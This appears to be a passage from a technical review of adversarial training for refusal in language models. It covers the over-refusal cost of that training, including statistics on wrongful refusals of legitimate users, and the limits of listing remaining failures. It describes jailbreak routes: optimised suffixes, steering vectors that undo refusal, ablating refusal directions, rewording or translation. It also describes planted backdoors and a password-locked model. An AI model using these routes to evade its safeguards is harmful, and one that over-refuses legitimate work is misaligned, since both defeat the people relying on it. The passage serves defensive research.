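Out of 1,000 borderline requests, the original Llama-3 would refuse about 100, the version with latent adversarial training 384 and the target-free version 195. Most users rarely send such requests. If one request in 100 is borderline, 1,000 ordinary requests include ten of them, and latent adversarial training would raise the number refused from one to about four. Someone whose work often involves sensitive subjects, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, would get many more of these extra refusals.

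Mistral's refusal rate on borderline requests changed little in absolute terms, rising from 12 in 1,000 before training to between 33 and 47 in 1,000 afterwards. The target-free method did worse on Mistral than three of the four older methods.

However, the figures for the older methods are suspiciously consistent. On all three models, latent adversarial training multiplied the original refusal rate by 3.86, ReFAT by 3.00, DeepRefusal by 3.24 and DAT by 2.75. Each factor reproduces that method's published rates to two decimal places. Separate measurements on different models would almost never agree so closely, which suggests that some of the figures were calculated from others. The target-free results do not follow this pattern.

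The exact rates for the older methods and the target-free method's advantage over them therefore need an independent check. Merzouk and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-8B and results on XSTest also support the general finding that latent adversarial training increases over-refusal.

The comparison may also favour the target-free method because its training data included 1,000 borderline requests from OR-Bench. These did not overlap with the test requests, but both sets came from the same source and were probably similar. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the other methods were trained on the same examples.

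### Why harmless requests are affected

Ordinary refusal training already causes some over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper on reducing over-refusal, reports that fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that look harmful to above 20%. In a small Qwen model, the probability of refusing even a normal request reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of training. Some of the over-refusal in the tables above may therefore come from refusal training itself rather than the perturbations.

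The usual explanation, as with circuit breakers, is that harmful and borderline requests have similar activations. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses gradients to examine how training on one affects the other. Suppose a request's refusal margin measures how strongly the model favours refusing it. A small training step on harmful examples changes the margin of a harmless request by approximately

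$$\Delta m \approx A + R .$$

$A$ is the effect of the part of the update in a small subspace associated with refusal, and $R$ is the effect of the rest. If $A > |R|$, the margin rises even when $R$ is negative. This condition held for 70.3% to 83.7% of the over-refused requests tested, across three models.

The effect was usually modest. The median ratio of $A$ to $|R|$ was between 1.16 and 1.25, so a typical case might have $A = 6$ and $R = -5$, which leaves a net push of 1 towards refusal. The predicted changes correlated only weakly with the actual ones (0.24 to 0.37), and this mechanism may not be the only cause, according to the paper.

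When Aziz and colleagues intervened on activations to restore refusal, their models began to refuse some harmless requests. Those requests had been closer to the refusal threshold than the harmless ones the models still answered.

Larger perturbations extend refusal to more harmless requests. When Chen and colleagues raised the perturbation strength above 15 on Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal rose clearly, AlpacaEval scores fell and robustness became slightly worse.

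Similarity to harmful requests may not explain every wrongful refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests share one direction, while the directions for wrongful refusals vary by task and lie in a different subspace. A developer may therefore need borderline examples from many kinds of task, since a correction learned on medical questions might not help with questions about fiction.

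### Ways to limit the cost

Developers can penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. DAT and the target-free method both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single next-token choice is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y p_{\theta_0}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y)}{p_\theta(y)} .$$

Here $p_{\theta_0}$ gives the original model's probabilities and $p_\theta$ the trained model's. Suppose the original begins an answer with probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability 0.1. If training changes both to 0.5, the penalty is 0.37. If training swaps the two probabilities, the penalty is 1.76.

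The penalty covers only the prompts the developer includes. DAT computes it on ordinary conversations, which may be why the model kept its general knowledge but answered fewer borderline requests. The target-free method also includes borderline requests, and computes the penalty with its perturbations applied. Because the penalty preserves the original model's behaviour, it also preserves any wrongful refusals that model made.

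Differences in the penalty's weight complicate the comparison between DAT and training on embedding perturbations alone. On Llama-3, DAT used a weight of 0.45 and the other method 0.25, and the two models answered the same share of XSTest requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, the weights were equal but DAT's search took twice as many steps, and the DAT model answered 46.4% of the requests and the other model 54.4%. On Llama-3, DAT's higher weight may have offset a drop in answered requests caused by its wider coverage, though the training prompts differed too.

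A developer could instead try to remove over-refusal after training, but this can undo some of the protection. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four ordinary chat models of up to 8 billion parameters to refuse fewer harmless requests. One method computes a direction for wrongful refusal, makes it perpendicular to the direction for justified refusal, and removes it from the activations.

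On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the share of hard OR-Bench requests answered from 43% to about 100%, while the MMLU score fell by only one point. Safety fell from 97% to 94% on plain harmful requests, and from 55% to 30% when jailbreak text was added. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed most of the drop in safety. The models had no adversarial training, so results could differ for models that had it.

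### Reading the frontier of robustness and compliance

Most methods have settings that trade robustness for compliance with harmless requests, so a single pair of scores can make a method look better or worse than it is. Plotting a point for each setting shows the whole trade-off. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The points that no other point dominates form the frontier.

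In Hu and colleagues' main comparison, DAT resists the combined attacks much better than latent adversarial training and answers about as many XSTest requests (five more out of 250). Training on generated prompts alone gives a model that answers more harmless requests than DAT but is less robust, so the choice between these two methods depends on how much over-refusal the developer will accept.

Hu and colleagues varied the KL weight and the number of search steps to measure the tradeoff between robustness and compliance with harmless requests. At a given level of compliance, DAT was more robust than MixAT and training on embedding perturbations. When tuned to answer nearly as many harmless requests as the original model, it was still about as robust as the earlier methods. But in this comparison they tested robustness only to inpainting, the attack that most resembles DAT's training data.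 The tradeoff might differ for a held-out attack, such as translation.

A developer can limit how much usefulness a defence may lose, then pick the safest setting within that limit. Assogba and colleagues did this for a steering defence, applying the limit to each measure of usefulness. With a limit of ten points, the safety score of Llama-3.1 8B rose from 67.5 to 74.1 out of 100. Without a limit, it reached 99.3, but the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 84.5% to 29.4%.

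### Training compute

Chen and colleagues timed how long each method takes to construct one perturbation.

| Method | Passes through the model | Time per perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | 20 | 0.85 seconds |
| ReFAT | 1 | 0.24 seconds |
| Target-free | 20 shared by 64 perturbations | 0.012 seconds |

The target-free method takes about 0.77 seconds to produce 64 perturbations, close to the time latent adversarial training takes to produce one. That is about 0.012 seconds per perturbation, or about 70 times faster. Because the method produces all 64 at once, it also needs about 64 times as much memory for activations during the search. It therefore gives more variety in similar time if the developer has enough memory.

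The compute a method needs also depends on how often it searches. The target-free method searches once every 20 weight updates, compared with once every four in Assogba and colleagues' version of latent adversarial training. DAT needs additional compute before training starts to generate 100,000 candidate prompts, run them all on the model and score the answers.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduced the cost of latent adversarial training in two ways. They froze the model and trained only a small correction to its activations at one layer:

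$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The rows of $R$ define a 64-dimensional subspace, and $W$ and $b$ set the activation's new value within it. The rest of the activation stays the same. For Llama-3.1 8B, this means training about half a million parameters, or 0.0066% of the model's parameter count.

They also searched for perturbations on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing the 25% of MLP neurons that mattered least to the loss, and then applied those perturbations to the full model during training. Removing 50% saved more computation but made the training much less effective. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the success rate of optimised suffixes rose from 33% to 89%, presumably because perturbations found on a copy that small no longer worked on the full model.

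Together, the two changes cut computation per training step by an average of 29.6% compared with latent adversarial training of the whole model. The reduction was 41% on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 16% on Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model tested. On the two smaller models, training steps took 12.7% to 31.8% less time, and peak memory fell by 56.6% to 73.8%.

These savings usually came with weaker protection. On Llama-3.1 8B, optimised suffixes succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% after full latent adversarial training. The models were classifiers for tasks such as judging film reviews and detecting spam, so the experiments do not show how well the method would preserve refusal in a chat model. He and his colleagues expect the computational savings to carry over to models that write text, but leave tests of robustness to future work.

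## Whether the uncovered regions can be listed

A developer who has extended refusal training would like a list of what it still doesn't cover. The list could consist of prompts that get harmful answers, regions of activation space where the model fails to refuse, or kinds of failure, such as failing to refuse requests translated into a low-resource language. There are too many prompts to list completely, and too many regions unless very few dimensions matter. A list of kinds of failure could be short enough to write down, but nobody knows how to show that such a list is complete.

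### Counting prompts

Llama-3 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A prompt of 20 tokens, about one sentence, is a series of 20 choices from that vocabulary, so the number of such prompts is

$$128{,}256^{20} \approx 10^{102}.$$

A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have got through about $4\times10^{35}$ of them.

Nearly all of these prompts are nonsense, but skipping the nonsense helps only with short prompts. If each token has ten sensible choices on average, there are $10^{20}$ sensible prompts of 20 tokens and $10^{100}$ of 100 tokens. Skipping nonsense would also miss many optimised suffixes.

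### Counting regions

Activations vary continuously, so a developer can't test them one by one but could test one point in each of many small regions. Suppose the activations of interest fill a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions, and the developer wants to cover it with balls of radius $r/2$. Volume grows as the $d$-th power of the radius, so each small ball has $2^{-d}$ of the large ball's volume. The number of small balls $N$ must therefore satisfy

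$$N \ge 2^d .$$

Dividing each of 4,096 dimensions into at least two intervals gives at least $2^{4096}$ regions, or about $10^{1233}$. The non-surjectivity results imply that prompts reach only scattered points in this space, but nobody has a map of those points that would let a developer skip the rest.

The number of regions to list falls sharply if refusal depends on only a few directions in activation space. Two activations with the same components along those directions then lead to the same decision, so the developer has to cover only a ball in the space those directions span.

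| Dimensions that matter | Balls of half the radius, at least | Balls of a tenth of the radius, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | $10^{1233}$ | $10^{4096}$ |
| 64 | $1.8\times10^{19}$ | $10^{64}$ |
| 10 | 1,024 | $10^{10}$ |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |

Going from 4,096 dimensions to 64 divides the first count by about $10^{1214}$ but still leaves far too many regions to test. With five dimensions, testing them all becomes easy. But these counts cover only one layer and one token position. If five dimensions mattered independently at each of 20 positions, there would be 100 dimensions in total and at least $10^{30}$ balls.

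A test at the centre of a ball is informative about the rest of the ball only if the model's behaviour changes slowly with distance. Half the radius is probably too coarse, so the right-hand column may be more realistic.

### How many dimensions matter

Ball and colleagues found that the jailbreak vectors of different attack types are similar, which is the best evidence that there are few uncovered regions. Subtracting even a vector computed from nonsense suffixes stopped many jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

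A model's activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone, which could make any two vectors computed from them look alike. To check for this, Ball and colleagues computed one vector for translation into Italian, which had failed as a jailbreak, and another for happiness. The jailbreak vectors were much more similar to each other than to either of these, so their similarity probably isn't just a result of the clustering.

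Similarity of this degree still leaves room for many dimensions. Suppose $n$ vectors of length one all have cosine $c$ with each other. The share of their total squared length that lies along their average direction is

$$\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}.$$

For 13 attack types and a cosine of 0.57, which is near the middle of the averages that Ball and colleagues measured, this share is 60%. The other 40% is spread evenly over 12 further dimensions, and every new attack type adds another dimension. Real cosines differ from pair to pair, so the remainder is probably spread less evenly.

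In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) counted dimensions by their effect on behaviour. They tested whether adding sets of one, two, three and five directions caused refusal, and whether removing them stopped it. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control improves until a set has $t$ directions and then levels off. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and more directions added little.

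However, even five directions did not reliably control refusal when the model declined harmless questions because an instruction told it to refuse everything. In Qwen, removing three or more directions also began to make the text incoherent, so the limit is less clear for that model.

Wang and colleagues found that several distinct directions controlled refusal about equally well, so the finding for harmful requests does not mean that only one direction matters. If a model refused only while each of ten components of its activation stayed above 0.5, lowering any one of them below that level would stop the refusal. A researcher who tried one would find that a single direction is enough, but a defence would have to protect all ten.

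Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a gradient search to look for such alternatives. The search sought vectors that cause refusal when added, stop it when removed, and otherwise leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended it to cones, each containing every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with weights of zero or more. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions whose directions influenced refusal. As the dimension grew, more of the directions in a cone worked poorly, though this effect was weaker in larger Qwen models.

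Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, that removing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this condition, although those found later had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together defeated refusal more often than removing the usual refusal direction.

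Text prompts can reach at least one of these independent directions, so the weakness is not confined to states that only steering can reach. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress this direction, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Their search for directions used the same target replies throughout, so it may have missed mechanisms that lead to other replies, and they say they cannot rule out that more regions exist.

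Refusal looks even less uniform when researchers compare different reasons for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the directions for 11 kinds of refusal typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Several components of refusal also remained in ablation experiments. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports that accounting for 80% of the variance in activations takes substantially more components for wrongful refusals than for justified ones. A few directions that describe justified refusals well may therefore miss much of what causes over-refusal.

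### Searching for behaviours without naming them

All of these studies look for refusal. A developer who wants to find unknown failures needs a search that does not specify the behaviour in advance. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, proposed one. It adds a vector $v$ of fixed length $R$ at an early layer and adjusts $v$ to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the objective is

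$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert = R}\ \sum_t \big\lVert h_t(v) - h_t(0)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $h_t(v)$ is the later activation at token $t$ with the vector added. Repeating the search from different random starts, with each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones, gives a varied set. A person then reads what the model writes under each vector.

The reasoning is that a random vector of the same length usually only rewords the reply, so a vector with an unusually large effect must act on something that the later layers use. The length needs tuning because short vectors do nothing and long ones produce gibberish.

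The search produced 32 vectors from a single harmful request to Qwen-14B-Chat. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as a question about a fantasy game, and two made it give real-world answers. These last two also worked on other harmful requests in longer conversations, although the model kept drifting into fiction or simulation. Subtracting one of them made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes.

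Planted backdoors gave a clearer test, because the right answer was known. Mack and Turner trained two versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic problems, but to praise cheese when a problem contained certain numbers and repeat a hostile phrase when it contained others. They trained 100 vectors on one problem that contained neither trigger. In each version, between one and three of the 100 vectors brought out each behaviour.

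The search failed on a third backdoor, which made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working when it saw certain numbers. No setting tried by hand revealed it. An objective that rewards large changes may be poorly suited to finding this kind of failure, because the faulty text looks almost the same as a correct solution. Many serious failures, such as a small flaw in computer code, could also differ only slightly from correct output.

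Even where the search works, failing to find a behaviour is only weak evidence that it is absent. Only one of the 100 vectors revealed the cheese behaviour in the chat version. If each vector has an independent 1% chance of revealing a behaviour, 100 vectors will miss it 37% of the time, rising to 90% if the chance is 0.1%. Using more vectors lowers these figures, but it doesn't help find a behaviour that the objective does not reward or one that needs different changes at different tokens.

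### When a search could be complete

Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), sets out conditions under which a search could recover every direction. It assumes that adding $v$ at the early layer changes the later activations by

$$\Delta(v) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} f_\ell\big(a_\ell^\top v\big)\,b_\ell + \epsilon(v).$$

Each term except the last is a simple unit that responds to $v$ along one input direction $a_\ell$ and writes to one output direction $b_\ell$. The last term, $\epsilon(v)$, is whatever this description leaves out. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the input directions are all perpendicular to each other, and the output directions are too, then a standard matrix decomposition of the first derivatives recovers them all. But a model 4,096 numbers wide can have at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, and models probably use many more that overlap. The version of the method that worked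 best in tests has no known guarantee of recovery, even when $\epsilon$ is zero.

The follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, used eight harmful instructions to learn 512 directions in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. At least 240 of them each appeared to undo refusal when added on its own, judging by whether replies were more likely to open with "Sure" than with "Sorry". The average absolute cosine between pairs of these directions was 0.36, compared with about 0.01 for random directions in a space this large. *Deep Causal Transcoding* argues that the 240 directions do not lie in a small subspace.

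The published figures allow a further check. For $n$ vectors of length one, the participation ratio

$$\frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j}\cos^2(v_i,v_j)}$$

is 1 if they all lie on one line and $n$ if they are all perpendicular. With a mean absolute cosine of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.19, the ratio for the 240 directions is about 6. Vectors with 40% of their squared length along one shared direction, and the rest spread evenly over 239 others, would give almost the same value. "About six dimensions" and "hundreds of dimensions" can thus both describe the same set.

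Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors may have a similar structure, with a strong common part and a long tail. If so, training against the common part would stop many familiar attacks, which may partly explain why gains from target-free training levelled off near 64 directions. But an attacker needs only one uncovered direction in the tail. Removing the average of the 240 directions defeated refusal better than removing any single one, so the model may normally rely on one main direction while responding to many others when they are added.

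A defence can look strong until someone searches that tail. Steering had succeeded on only 6.2% of requests to Zou and colleagues' circuit-broken Mistral-7B. With a direction from the new search, applied at four times the calibrated strength, it succeeded on 62%.

The method also failed to recover most of the mathematical ability that one model had locked behind a password. The model's accuracy was 3% without the password and 65% with it. The best direction raised accuracy without the password to 23%, closing about a third of the gap.

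Developers can at least estimate how much a particular search is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, a method from statistics, divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the total number of failures sampled. If 200 sampled failures include 12 kinds seen only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is roughly 12/200, or 6%. This assumes that the next failure comes from the same search. An attacker who looks elsewhere can find new kinds far more often, and the estimate doesn't measure how harmful they are.

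### Patching weak layers

A list of weak regions also applies only to one set of weights, and the training that repairs one region can change others. Gu and colleagues saw signs of this when they fine-tuned models against random perturbations, a method they call layer-wise adversarial patch training. They collected 4,862 cases in which perturbing one layer had turned a safe reply into a harmful one, trained on 60% of them for 20 steps, and kept the rest for testing. They then averaged the new weights with the old ones, choosing the proportions so that accuracy on a common-sense test fell by no more than five points.

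| Model | Weakest layer before | Weakest layer after | Success rate there before | Success rate there after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (base) | 17 | 16 | 33% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9 | 7 | 60% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 27 | 14 | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 | 19 | 36% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 23 | 15 | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 | 14 | 35% | 30% |

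Vulnerability fell across the network, including at layers that the training did not target, which suggests that developers do not have to repair each layer separately. But in all six models, a different layer was the weakest after training. Gu and colleagues warn that their method may lead to "whack-a-mole", in which weaknesses reappear in new places.

The evidence that success rates fell is stronger than the evidence that the weakest layer moved. Several layers often have similar rates, so small errors can change which one has the highest. In another of the paper's tests, the weakest layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training was already layer 19, the layer to which it supposedly moved. After training, the rates are lower and closer together, which makes the weakest layer even less certain.

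A request that fails at one layer tends to fail at others, so sorting failures by request may give a more stable list than sorting them by layer. The list can include only requests that someone has tested.

### Failures that no efficient test can find

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that any general method could produce a complete list. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so that no efficient test finds it. Their main result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which let the holder of a secret key sign messages in a way that anyone can check but nobody else can forge.

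The backdoored classifier gives the same output as one without the backdoor unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ, so if forging is infeasible, such a tester can't find the backdoor. The trainer can activate it at will because they hold the key needed to produce valid signatures.

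A tester who can read the weights might notice the code that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved a stronger result for one kind of simple classifier, built from random features. Such a classifier's backdoor stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data, provided that a certain mathematical problem about lattices is hard to solve. They did not prove this for large language models in general.

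So no efficient method can list every failure of every possible model. But the theorem concerns a trainer who deliberately hides a backdoor with cryptography. Ordinary refusal failures come from gaps in training, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to protect them with a signature scheme. Automated attacks often find jailbreaks, which suggests that many of these failures are not well hidden.

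A developer may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. If the trigger depends on exact wording, paraphrasing every prompt before the model reads it could remove the trigger. Paraphrasing may not stop ordinary jailbreaks, though, because many of them work through their meaning.

### Estimating the risk without a list

A developer who can't list the remaining failures can still ask how often they will occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the quantity to estimate as

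$$q = \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big].$$

Here $x$ is an input drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal D$, $M(x)$ is the model's output, and $C$ is 1 if the output has the unwanted property. If we sample $n$ inputs and the failure probability $q$ is far below $1/n$, we will almost always count zero failures, so we cannot use the count to distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. The difference matters at scale because, at a billion requests a day, a failure with probability $10^{-9}$ would happen about once a day.

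Wu and Hilton studied a simple case in which the unwanted output is a single token. One of their approaches, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the token more likely, then weights each input to correct for the change. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this approach often fails for the rarest tokens because the search finds no input that triggers them, so the estimate is zero.

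Another approach splits each activation into a part $a$ along the direction that favours the token and a remainder $b$. Combining every $a$ with every $b$ turns 1,000 observed activations into a million artificial ones, some of which may trigger the token. This treats the two parts as independent, which can produce errors. Suppose failure requires both a large $a$ and a large $b$, and each occurs once in 1,000 inputs but they never occur together. The true probability of failure is zero, but the method's estimate is about one in a million. Parulekar and Liu found that this approach tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

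Their own method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Let $s$ be a score for how close an activation $V$ is to triggering the token, and let the thresholds $L_1 < \dots < L_K$ rise until the last one means that the token appears. With $L_0$ low enough to include everything,

$$q = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(s(V)\ge L_k \mid s(V)\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

The method starts with a sample of activations, discards those below the first threshold, and replaces them with copies of the rest, moved slightly so that they differ. It then repeats this for each remaining threshold. If a tenth of the sample remains after each discard, nine rounds reach a probability of $10^{-9}$, which plain sampling could measure only with billions of inputs.

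The method moves activations according to a distribution fitted to observed ones, which adds the assumption that the fit holds in the rare region that matters. The fit may be poor there, and some of the activations the method visits may be reachable only by steering, not by any prompt. The resulting probability is therefore, at best, exact for the fitted distribution rather than for real prompts.

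Parulekar and Liu tested estimates of probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ in models with one, two and four layers. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, their method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who fears a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer that bias.

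These tests differ greatly from tests of refusal in leading models. Those models are far larger than the models tested, and a harmful reply is a long text that can take many forms, so no single token identifies it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with whole replies from practical models. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model shows a given bad behaviour, even when the behaviour is too rare to appear in a few tries. The highest probability in a set of queries tends to grow predictably as the set gets larger. They fit this trend on a small test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. Their forecasts held when the number of queries grew by up to a thousandfold.

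The forecast assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the test and that the trend will continue. Separate clusters of failures can make the forecast wrong. A test of 100 queries has a 90% chance of missing a language that users write in for one query in 1,000, and a trend fitted to the other queries may not reflect how the model behaves in that language.

Like the risk bound for generated training data, every such estimate is an average over a distribution, and attackers do not sample from $\mathcal D$. These methods therefore suit accidental failures among ordinary users better than deliberate attacks.

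### Certified bounds

A certificate avoids this problem by ruling out every change of a stated kind, however an attacker chooses it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a widely used method for image classifiers, and the same mathematics applies to an activation. The developer adds random normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, runs the model many times and takes the majority decision. If the model refuses with probability $p > 1/2$ under this noise, no shift of the activation shorter than

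$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority decision. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is 2.33σ.

In high dimensions this is a small distance. Noise in 4,096 dimensions has a typical length of 64σ, so the model has to refuse reliably under noise about 27 times as long as the certified shift. The certified distance grows slowly with more sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy runs end in refusal, the developer can certify 2.75σ with 95% confidence, but certifying 4σ takes about 95,000 such runs. Each certificate also covers only one request, and it applies to the majority vote rather than to the model running normally.

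Certificates for text make different assumptions. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense against added tokens in which a safety filter checks the prompt and shortened versions of it. If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, deleting tokens from the end one at a time eventually restores the original request. The system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version, so it catches the attack whenever the filter would have flagged the original request.

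Protecting against tokens inserted anywhere takes much more computation. Checking every way to delete up to three tokens from a 40-token prompt takes 10,701 runs of the filter, including one on the full prompt. The guarantee also doesn't cover rewording, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it, because deleting tokens from the reworded request does not generally restore the original. These are two of the simplest ways to get past refusal training.
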